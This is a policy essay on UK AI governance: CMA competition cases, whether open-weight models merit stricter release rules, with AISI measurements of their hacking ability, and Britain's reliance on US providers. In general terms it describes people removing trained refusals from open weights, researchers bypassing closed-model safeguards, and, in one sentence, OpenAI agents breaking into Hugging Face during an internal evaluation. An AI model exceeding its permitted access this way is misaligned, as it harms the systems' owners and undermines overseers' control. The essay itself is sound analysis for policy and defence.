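Suppose a small British company builds an assistant for solicitors on an open-weight model. Its customers keep contracts in Word and correspondence in Outlook. Copilot is already in both programs, while the newcomer depends on the access Microsoft gives outsiders. A conduct requirement could oblige Microsoft to give competing assistants the same access as Copilot, with the customer's permission and suitable security checks. Solicitors could then choose between the two on quality and price.

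Such a requirement is still some way off. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final designation decision, after which the CMA would have to design and consult on any access rule. ITPro's *CMA launches Microsoft probe amid software licensing concerns* reported that whether AI tools could work together was a key focus from the start, so the CMA has at least been collecting relevant evidence.

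### Why chips are harder to reach

Neither tool fits a shortage of chips very well. Merger control can stop a chip company from buying another firm. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, a British processor designer. The CMA warned that Nvidia could restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022 amid opposition from several regulators. But most of Nvidia's present strength comes from making products that developers want, which merger control cannot address.

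The SMS regime applies to digital activities, and selling a physical chip does not obviously qualify. The CMA might have a better argument for applying it to the software that programmers use to run models on Nvidia's chips, because supplying software counts as a digital activity. The CMA can also investigate under the Competition Act if a dominant supplier punishes customers for buying from a competitor.

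Even a successful case against a chip maker would not create more manufacturing capacity. The CMA has more influence over who can rent chips in Britain, and on what terms, because cloud services are digital activities. Requiring a designated cloud company to treat outside developers as fairly as its own would probably help more than such a case, but the CMA has not designated any firm in cloud services.

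### Does the CMA act too late?

The cloud work supports the complaint that regulation is slow. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the CMA a year later. If the CMA designates Microsoft in February 2027, it will do so more than four years after the study began, and the designation will cover business software, not cloud services. Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion article, argues that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions, and calls for enforceable commitments to be made quickly. The steps that AWS and Microsoft announced in March 2026 were not conduct requirements, so the CMA cannot fine either company under the SMS regime for abandoning them.

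The delay is partly built into the law. The CMA cannot designate a firm until its power is substantial and entrenched, and by then competitors may have left and customers may have organised their work around its products. The forward-looking test helps a little, because the CMA can consider how the market is likely to develop, but the firm must already be powerful in the activity when the CMA makes its decision.

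Acting earlier would have had drawbacks too. In 2023 a regulator might have concluded that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would decide who led the market, but strong competitors have since appeared and the two companies have loosened their ties. If the CMA had blocked Microsoft's $10 billion investment, it might have weakened OpenAI while it was challenging Google. Stopping Microsoft from hiring Inflection's team would have saved a competitor with few users.

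The complaint that the CMA acts too late is more convincing for cloud services than for models. The leading models have changed several times since 2023, while AWS and Microsoft have remained far ahead of other cloud providers and very few of their customers leave. The CMA has less reason to wait on cloud services, where the evidence has been consistent for years.

### Did pressure for growth soften enforcement?

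In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, initially as interim chair. They wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In May they issued a "strategic steer", a statement of priorities that the CMA must take into account but need not follow in individual cases. The steer asked it to support growth and investment, use its digital powers proportionately, and consider whether regulators abroad were already dealing with a global deal, a category that includes most AI partnerships.

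The CMA issued its OpenAI decision about six weeks after the change of chair. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested pressure for growth had guided the result, and that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry began, although the CMA had been gathering evidence since December 2023. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes one critic, Rosa Curling, who helps run the campaign group Foxglove. In the same article, Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, replied that Microsoft had not moved from influence to control.

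The earlier decisions support Bamford. Under the previous chair, the CMA had already found that it had no jurisdiction over three of the four other partnerships. Bamford had signed the Mistral and Alphabet decisions, which use much the same reasoning. The OpenAI case was closer than either, though. The CMA removed many crucial details from the published version because they were commercially confidential, so outsiders can follow the argument but cannot check how strong the evidence of control was.

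The steer is more likely to have affected the choice of remedies. The independent cloud group recommended SMS investigations into AWS and Microsoft, but the board opened only one, into Microsoft's software. For cloud services themselves, it accepted voluntary steps from both companies. A regulator told to be proportionate would be expected to do this, but it could also be a sensible way to get some changes quickly, since an SMS investigation takes nine months before the CMA can impose anything. The CMA has continued to press the companies by publicly calling the steps insufficient, and it designated Google and Apple after receiving the steer. If the same barriers remain after further reviews and the CMA still has not investigated AWS, the critics' explanation will be harder to dismiss.

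### Proposals to change the CMA's powers

In January 2026 Starmer's government proposed changes that could affect future AI cases more than the steer has. Osborne Clarke's *UK government consults on major reforms to competition processes* (2026) explains that committees of the CMA's board would replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases, which has raised concerns about independence. The change might matter because an independent group and the board favoured different courses in the cloud case. Ministers appoint the board's chair and had replaced one a year before the proposal.

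The government also wanted to limit the factors that the CMA can use to find material influence or measure a share of supply. JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA’s Competition Regime* describes an exhaustive list of criteria for share of supply. Such a list would help companies predict whether the CMA could review a deal. But the CMA established jurisdiction over the Inflection deal by counting website visits rather than using a traditional measure such as sales or number of workers. If the new list excluded such measures, the CMA might struggle to review a similar deal involving a free chatbot. Omitting dependence on a cloud supplier from the list of sources of influence would weaken the CMA more, because compute has been central to several of the partnerships.

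Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* doubts that the changes would make the CMA less willing to intervene in deals centred on the United Kingdom. That may be true of an ordinary takeover, but the AI partnerships mostly involved American companies and depended on whether the CMA had jurisdiction at all. The CMA nevertheless supported the "vast majority" of the package in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*. The proposals would strengthen the CMA in one respect, by giving it greater powers to investigate algorithms in competition and consumer cases, which could help it check whether an assistant steers shoppers towards its owner's products. The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* page still listed the responses as under analysis after Burnham had replaced Starmer.

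## Should published weights face stricter rules than models behind an interface?

The CMA has a good reason to welcome published weights, since they can hold down the price of closed models. The case for treating them more strictly rests on security, and it has four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall published weights or correct the copies that other people hold.
2. People with a copy can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
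3. Open models follow the frontier closely, so abilities that are dangerous in a closed model soon reach anyone who wants them.
4. A British rule on publication would reduce the harm that follows.

If all four are true, it makes sense to ask for more proof of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it opens an interface. Supporters of stricter rules tend to focus on recall, safeguards and speed, and say less about whether a British rule would work.

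### Copies that nobody can withdraw

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model from everyone, as George Balston explains in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. Nobody could have carried out such an order if the model's weights had been published, because other people would already have had the files.

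A developer that starts with an interface can publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Researchers and businesses go without the weights while the developer waits, but that disadvantage ends when it publishes them.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private controls them only as long as its security holds. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the files online for anyone to download.

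### Safeguards after release

Balston describes two sorts of safeguard. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and this training is built into the weights. They can also run a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. People who have the weights can remove the trained refusals, often quickly and at very little cost, and can run the model without the classifier.

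Hosting companies do not necessarily run a classifier on their customers' requests and answers. RUSI reports that none of five prominent hosts (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) described a mandatory classifier for every request and answer in its published documentation. Where a host offered a classifier, customers could generally decide whether and how to use it. The hosts may do more than they document, but they are not required to.

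The safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. AISI reported in 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for all users at once and ban the people who exploited it.

Longer-lasting protection may be possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and AISI, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models learned little of this material and withstood sustained attempts to teach it to them afterwards. They could still use such information if someone supplied it with a question. The method may also work less well for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

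### How AISI measured the distance to the frontier

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In July 2026, the institute published its own measurements of the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It chose two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open model at hacking when it was released.

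Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would normally need to solve them. A technically minded person with little security knowledge could solve 18, while 25 required one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight would challenge an expert with more than ten.

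AISI converted the scores into a lag in months by finding the first closed model that performed about as well as each open model and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, so its lag was four months.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

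| Open model | Test | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Matched Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Matched Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

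AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack, where a closed model that was not at the frontier beat it.

The result for short tasks is fairly solid. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four levels of difficulty, and the comparison did not change when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models do much more work on each. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The claim that the gap has narrowed is less certain, since it rests on two models from 2026 and on 2025 tests that AISI has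 not published in the same detail. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to tune its set-up to get the best out of them, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run against the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker may not need the better model if a cheaper one allows forty attempts for the same price as one.

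### What a lag in months says about harm

AISI values the lag because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards. A shorter lag could leave more organisations exposed when that happens. If a flaw affected 1,000 organisations and 15 per cent of those still exposed installed the fix each month, about 320 would remain exposed after seven months, compared with about 520 after four. These numbers are invented, but slow repairs are common, which is why a few months matter.

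An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought one of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, an open model released two months later, matched the models of February, so its four-month lag included that advance. If the lag had stayed the same, an open equivalent of the April models would have appeared between August and November, but AISI warned that its result did not predict this.

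The measured lag is also shortest on the day an open model is released and then grows until a better one is released, which a single figure doesn't show. If no better open model had appeared by October, the best one would still have been at February's level, eight months behind.

This evidence does not measure how much damage open models do. AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there would not necessarily succeed against a well-defended bank, though it may succeed against a small council with old software. The fact that closed models are more capable does not protect that council. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

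Figures on actual attacks do not settle whether published weights should face stricter rules. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister tells MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He does not say how many involved open models, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

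According to RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. It cites an OpenAI report on a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. Such cases are biased evidence on whether open models are the smaller problem. OpenAI could find the network because it could see what its users were doing. A gang that runs its own copy of a model leaves no record with any developer, so we would expect to hear less about such gangs even if there were many.

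### What MPs and ministers have said

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that models with open weights are difficult to control after release. It noted that these models are also easy to adopt, and that Chinese developers were publishing more and more of them. The MPs expected the models' low cost to speed up their adoption around the world, and thought foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy. They also cited Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

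The committee listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, directly after the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. A power to halt deployment would not reach the copies of an open model that people already had, so any protection that depends on the model's developer has to come before release.

The committee thought that no single approach was sufficient, so a special rule for weights would not have satisfied it. Its other recommendations range from a general duty on developers to prevent harm to an international convention.

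Ministers have been less definite. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, Narayan recognised that open models could bring significant benefits for innovation, competition and transparency, but warned that malicious users could remove safeguards and adapt a model for harmful purposes. Narayan advised consumers and businesses to choose the system that suited them and consider whether they trusted the organisation hosting it. That advice is sensible for a business worried about its own data, but it doesn't protect people from harm caused by models that others use.

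Burnham's language in November 2026 was more restrictive. In Byrne's transcript, he says that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with publishing weights, since a developer cannot control who gets a file that anyone can copy. But Burnham was introducing broad principles for Britain's G20 presidency, and he did not turn the remark into a rule on publication.

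The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) emphasises humans always keeping control of AI systems. Burnham's principle of control includes being able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers, but with an open model the duty would have to fall on whoever runs each copy. His principles of transparency and independent verification are easier to apply to both, because experts can examine either kind of model before release.

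### Investigating a crime without the developer

When someone uses ChatGPT to plan a fraud, the police can ask OpenAI for the account records. Balston argues in the RUSI commentary that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminals use them routinely. He wants police, policymakers and researchers to develop the necessary relationships, guidance and skills now.

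How much investigators can learn about a criminal's use of an open model depends largely on where the model runs. If the criminal uses a hosting company, that company may have the customer's name, payment details and requests. It may also rent its chips from another company, so investigators could have two firms to approach, neither of which made the model. If the criminal runs the model on private equipment, investigators have no such supplier to question. RUSI estimates that the machines needed to run a leading open model of July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. That would put off most petty fraudsters, but not a large scam operation. Smaller models can run on far cheaper machines.

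The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets the authorities obtain information from "telecommunications operators", a term that Parliament defined very broadly. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, so a request typed into a hosted model may well count. It is less obvious that every company hosting a model is a telecommunications operator. Even if a company is one, the police can only collect records that exist. Ministers can order an operator to keep data about communications, such as who connected and when, for up to a year, but not what people wrote.

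For a private copy, the police would have to seize the machine or get a warrant to hack into it, and they need a suspect before they can do either. The developer of a closed model may notice the crime and report it.

Clearer powers would help with models already in circulation, which no future publication rule can do. They would not stop a developer from publishing anything, and they would be useful whether or not Parliament decided to regulate release.

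### Harm compared with what?

Opponents of stricter rules object that a list of bad things people could do with an open model proves very little. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and other models. The right question, on this view, is how much harm the release would add:

*added risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not*

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a procedure. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked earlier studies of misuse against this procedure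 and found that most had skipped some steps.

The test does not always favour openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues thought the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They thought the added risk from fake intimate images of real people was considerable, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. Their method is still useful, but the finding on software flaws is out of date because the models of 2026 are far better at hacking than those they considered.

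The risk added by publishing weights can differ greatly between British developers. Suppose a company in Leeds wants to publish a model that is slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. Anyone who would misuse it can already download something better, so the added risk is close to nil. If a London laboratory published a model as good as the best closed ones, attackers would, on AISI's figures, get that ability several months earlier than they otherwise would. A rule that treated both releases alike because both involve weights would be far too strict for the Leeds company or too lax for the London laboratory.

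A serious problem with comparing each release only with the one before it is that small increases can add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that lets people solve at most three more AISI tasks out of 70. Eight developers could each pass that test in turn and together add 24 tasks, about a third of the total. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, or by deciding in advance which abilities are dangerous however slowly they arrive.

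How much risk an open release adds also depends on what it is compared with. If criminals can get past the safeguards of closed models, part of the harm from an open release would happen anyway. But the comparison should also count a closed developer's ability to cut off a criminal halfway through. Because the evidence is thin on both sides, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Opponents of regulation would make the government prove the added risk, while a regulator worried about permanent mistakes would ask the developer to show that it was small.

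### Outside checks and defence

Opponents of strict rules also argue that openness makes AI safer. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics published the open letter *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said that people could abuse closed ones too and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing its models' weights.

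The letter is right that outsiders can learn things from weights that they cannot learn through an interface. AISI says that some safety research, including some by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to weights. With published weights, an outside researcher can repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed or retired it by then. Some organisations, such as hospitals or defence contractors, might be unwilling to send details of their networks' weaknesses to another company, and open models let them defend those networks without doing so.

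Scrutiny can protect honest users from a faulty model, as it does with ordinary software, but the comparison works less well for misuse. If researchers find a flaw in an open-source web server, its developers publish a correction, and the people who run the server have every reason to install it. If researchers find that a model with published weights will help with an attack, the person running it may be the attacker, who will keep using the old version even after a safer one is released.

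A rule aimed only at open models could also draw attention away from risks inside AI companies. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation were running on a model that the company controlled. This is a good reason to regulate some closed models more, but published weights would still be hard to recall.

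### Whom would a British rule bind?

The greatest weakness in the case for stricter rules is that Britain does not make most of the models concerned, and a Chinese developer that publishes in China does not need the UK's permission. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are now the default choice for open weights worldwide.

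Both articles argue that the United States should respond with more open models. Hedlin would make safer ones a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a "safe harbor", which normally means legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models already exempts open-weight models made by American companies. If that is right, the review leaves out models whose release cannot be reversed.

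A strict British rule would therefore apply mainly to British developers that publish weights, such as universities, start-ups and the image-model company Stability AI, and to companies that host models for British customers. It could also apply to Google DeepMind, which helps make Google's open Gemma models. Most British developers that publish weights are well behind the Chinese leaders, so if releases are judged by the risk they add, there is least reason to restrict theirs. British users could still download Chinese models, and might rely on them more if domestic alternatives disappeared.

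Narayan said in October that open distribution is one reason why no country can protect itself alone. That supports better defences and international agreement more than a national ban. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. A convention that included China could reach developers that a British statute cannot, though it would take time to negotiate and longer to enforce.

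*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right "chokepoints", where few suppliers stand between users and what they need. Britain makes few of the chips that run these models, so its best chokepoints are probably the hosts that sell access to British customers. It could require these hosts to run a classifier, which would protect against misuse by people who need a host but not by those who can afford their own machines.

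### Release in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight advanced AI, argues that a government does not have to be for or against publication, though *Guardrails for growth* and the open letter could suggest otherwise. It proposes "tiered release", in which a developer would open a model only when there was credible evidence that its risks could be mitigated. It also supports open models for research and for giving more people access to powerful tools.

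A developer might first offer a model through an interface and watch how people misuse it, then give the weights to approved researchers, and finally publish them. A developer could publish a weak model's weights immediately. A model with dangerous abilities might stay behind the interface until defences improved or equally capable models were already in circulation. If the rules set the starting stage by a model's abilities rather than by whether it is called "open", most small developers would never have to wait.

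Deciding what counts as credible evidence is the difficult part. Someone could remove a published model's refusals of dangerous requests, so its developer has to show what the model could do without them. Before publishing two open models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far a determined abuser could push the larger one in biology and hacking, and compared the result with its own closed models and other companies' open ones. It concluded that even when pushed this way, the model did not reach the level OpenAI classed as high risk and added little to what open models could already do. OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside body could repeat the tests.

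Sharing weights with approved researchers also carries a risk, as the LLaMA leak showed. A tiered system would need thresholds, but the committee found that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. If such a system were introduced now, developers or a regulator without instructions from Parliament would make the most important decisions.

### Which premises hold up

Published weights cannot be recalled, and users can remove the refusals that developers rely on today as safeguards. Filtering the training data may produce a safeguard that is harder to remove for biology. AISI's study supports the claim that open models follow closely behind closed ones, but only for hacking and on evidence from two models. The claim that a British rule would reduce harm has the least support. It is plausible when a developer within reach of British law wants to publish a model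 clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, and requiring stricter proof of safety before release is justified in that case. A British rule would have almost no effect on the Chinese models that now lead the field, and spending money on repairing weak networks would do more good.

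## Does reliance on a few foreign providers make open models more valuable to Britain?

Open models are more valuable to a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, because an organisation with its own copy of the weights and a machine to run them can carry on if a foreign company or government withdraws a service. In 2026 the US government twice interrupted British access to American models, first for customers and then for official testers. Open models would have helped only a little either time, but would help much more in a wider or longer cut-off.

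### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

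The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the directive denied British customers a model because of an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

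American organisations regained access first, when the US government let a group of them use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not keep the model available in Britain.

A British firm that had been using Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Opus 4.8 at the time, so most firms would have gained little by switching to one. They would have gained much more if the directive had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American developer.

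That is plausible. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed the government's approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but sources quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* disputed this.

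### Britain's testers lose early access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

Politico reported the explanation on 24 September: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

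Accounts differ on how binding this was. Stan and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), call it a request, while Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says the White House ordered companies to stop. It had ended by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Narayan. That was nearly six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. In the meantime, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

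Testing every Chinese open model in those six weeks would not have shown AISI what Mythos 5.1 could do, and AISI could not buy access to that model because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States. Testing open models helps British officials understand what anyone can download, but it is no substitute for seeing the most capable closed models.

### Public money for British suppliers

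The government had begun trying to widen supply well before either interruption. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for Starmer's government in January 2025, recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI by 2030 and a state unit to back British AI companies. That unit, Sovereign AI, opened its £500 million fund on 16 April 2026. Its website, *Backing British AI Startups*, advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to 1 million GPU-hours for each start-up. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised chip for training and running models.

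The fund had backed eight companies by late April, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*. They included Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on algorithms that learn from experience. The fund has since invested in Potential Sciences, which applies AI to chemistry, and the chip designer Fractile. In November it joined a $70 million investment round for the defence company Agon. Wraight (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* that the state did not disclose its share. While it keeps such figures private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the £500 million it has committed.

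None of the four companies sells a general-purpose language model that could replace Claude or ChatGPT. Another company on the fund's list, the drug designer Isomorphic Labs, began as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The fund's usual investments are also too small to pay for a leading model. Even £10 million (about $13 million) is far below the $50 million or more that consultants thought it cost to create one in 2023.

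Demand for public compute is far greater than supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) says the unit received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful public machine, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the OECD. Running nonstop, they would provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The applicants asked for the equivalent of about 17 months of the whole machine, which university researchers also need.

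In June the unit doubled the compute available to the start-ups it backs. ComplexDiscovery's *Britain bets billions on sovereign AI as London Tech Week opens* reports that Starmer announced a £400 million plan to buy more computing capacity in the same week. The government has also sought to buy from British AI companies. In August it launched a £100 million competition for firms that could help improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). A reliable buyer may do more for a small supplier than a grant, because a buyer gives investors a reason to expect revenue.

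### The package for open-source developers

Narayan announced separate support for open-source developers on 10 June, two days before the US directive. It included 160,000 GPU-hours worth over £500,000, mentoring from the government's in-house AI team, and a board of young developers to advise ministers, according to the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026). Only the strongest projects from a hackathon the government ran with Nvidia the previous weekend could receive the GPU-hours. The winners included WaitWise, a tool that finds hospital patients overlooked on waiting lists and drafts letters to them.

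According to Alford (2026), in *Open Source AI Builder Pack*, each project would get 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, so there was enough computing time for eight to 16 projects. That amount is useful for adapting and testing an existing model, but not enough to create a competitive general-purpose one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, more than a hundred times the largest award.

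A single start-up backed by Sovereign AI can receive up to six times as much compute as all the open-source projects together. The open-source projects' total allocation would occupy Isambard-AI for about 29 hours. Narayan said that the best AI tools would not come from "a handful of companies" behind closed doors, but his department put much more money into companies that were free to keep their models closed.

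Private organisations have paid for some of the rest. Mozilla's charitable foundation added a £10,000 stipend to the government's package. In 2025 Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for a fellowship that places AI experts in government to build open-source tools. That grant was worth more than the compute in the government's package. The fellows have worked on tools for areas from education to policing, which departments can keep and adapt. But Meta was promoting its own open models when it made the grant, so ministers should be wary of relying on its advice about which models to use.

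### Agreements with foreign companies

While backing British suppliers, ministers have signed agreements with the foreign companies that Britain already depends on. In February 2025, Anthropic agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services and to share its research on AI's economic effects. That July, OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, while the government agreed to look for ways to use AI in areas such as justice and education. In the same month, Google Cloud offered to help train 100,000 civil servants and move departments off outdated systems. In December, Google DeepMind agreed to give British researchers priority access to its scientific tools and set out a plan for an automated laboratory. It also has a research agreement with the institute.

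The government has kept adding to these arrangements. *London Tech Week 2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in June to work with the government on responsible development, and that both would join a working group on AI and jobs.

None of the agreements is exclusive, since the government has signed with direct competitors. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are not legally binding and leave later purchasing decisions open. Critics worry more about what happens in practice. Campaigners told the Guardian that the Google Cloud deal was "dangerously naive", partly because it could increase reliance on an American company. If thousands of officials learn to work with one company's tools, a department that wants to change supplier will have to retrain staff and rebuild its systems, even if its contract lets it leave at any time.

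Ministers had presented the Google deal as a way to escape lock-in, because many departments were paying for old systems that were hard to replace. But departments that switched could then find it hard to leave Google. When the government chose Anthropic in January 2026 to help build an assistant for jobseekers, Anthropic said civil servants would learn to maintain the system without its help. That would make the surrounding software easier to keep running, but the assistant would still need another model if Claude became unavailable.

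No agreement with a company can protect Britain from an order by that company's own government. Anthropic had a memorandum with Britain in June 2026 but still had to cut off its British users. A better contract might have secured a refund or help moving to another supplier.

### Four ways for a hospital to obtain a model

Suppose an NHS hospital trust, which runs one or more hospitals, wants a model to summarise patients' notes and draft letters. It could pay for a foreign closed model, contract with two providers, run a foreign open model itself, or buy a model built in Britain.

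| Option | Who can switch it off? | Who can inspect it? | Who patches it? | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign interface | The developer, the cloud company that resells it, or the developer's government | The developer, and AISI if it gets access | The developer, for everyone at once | About £10,000 a month in the example below |
| Two providers | Each provider can stop its own service; one government could stop both if they share a home country | Each developer, and AISI if it gets access | Each developer, though the trust has to test both models | Similar charges for use, plus a second set of connections and tests |
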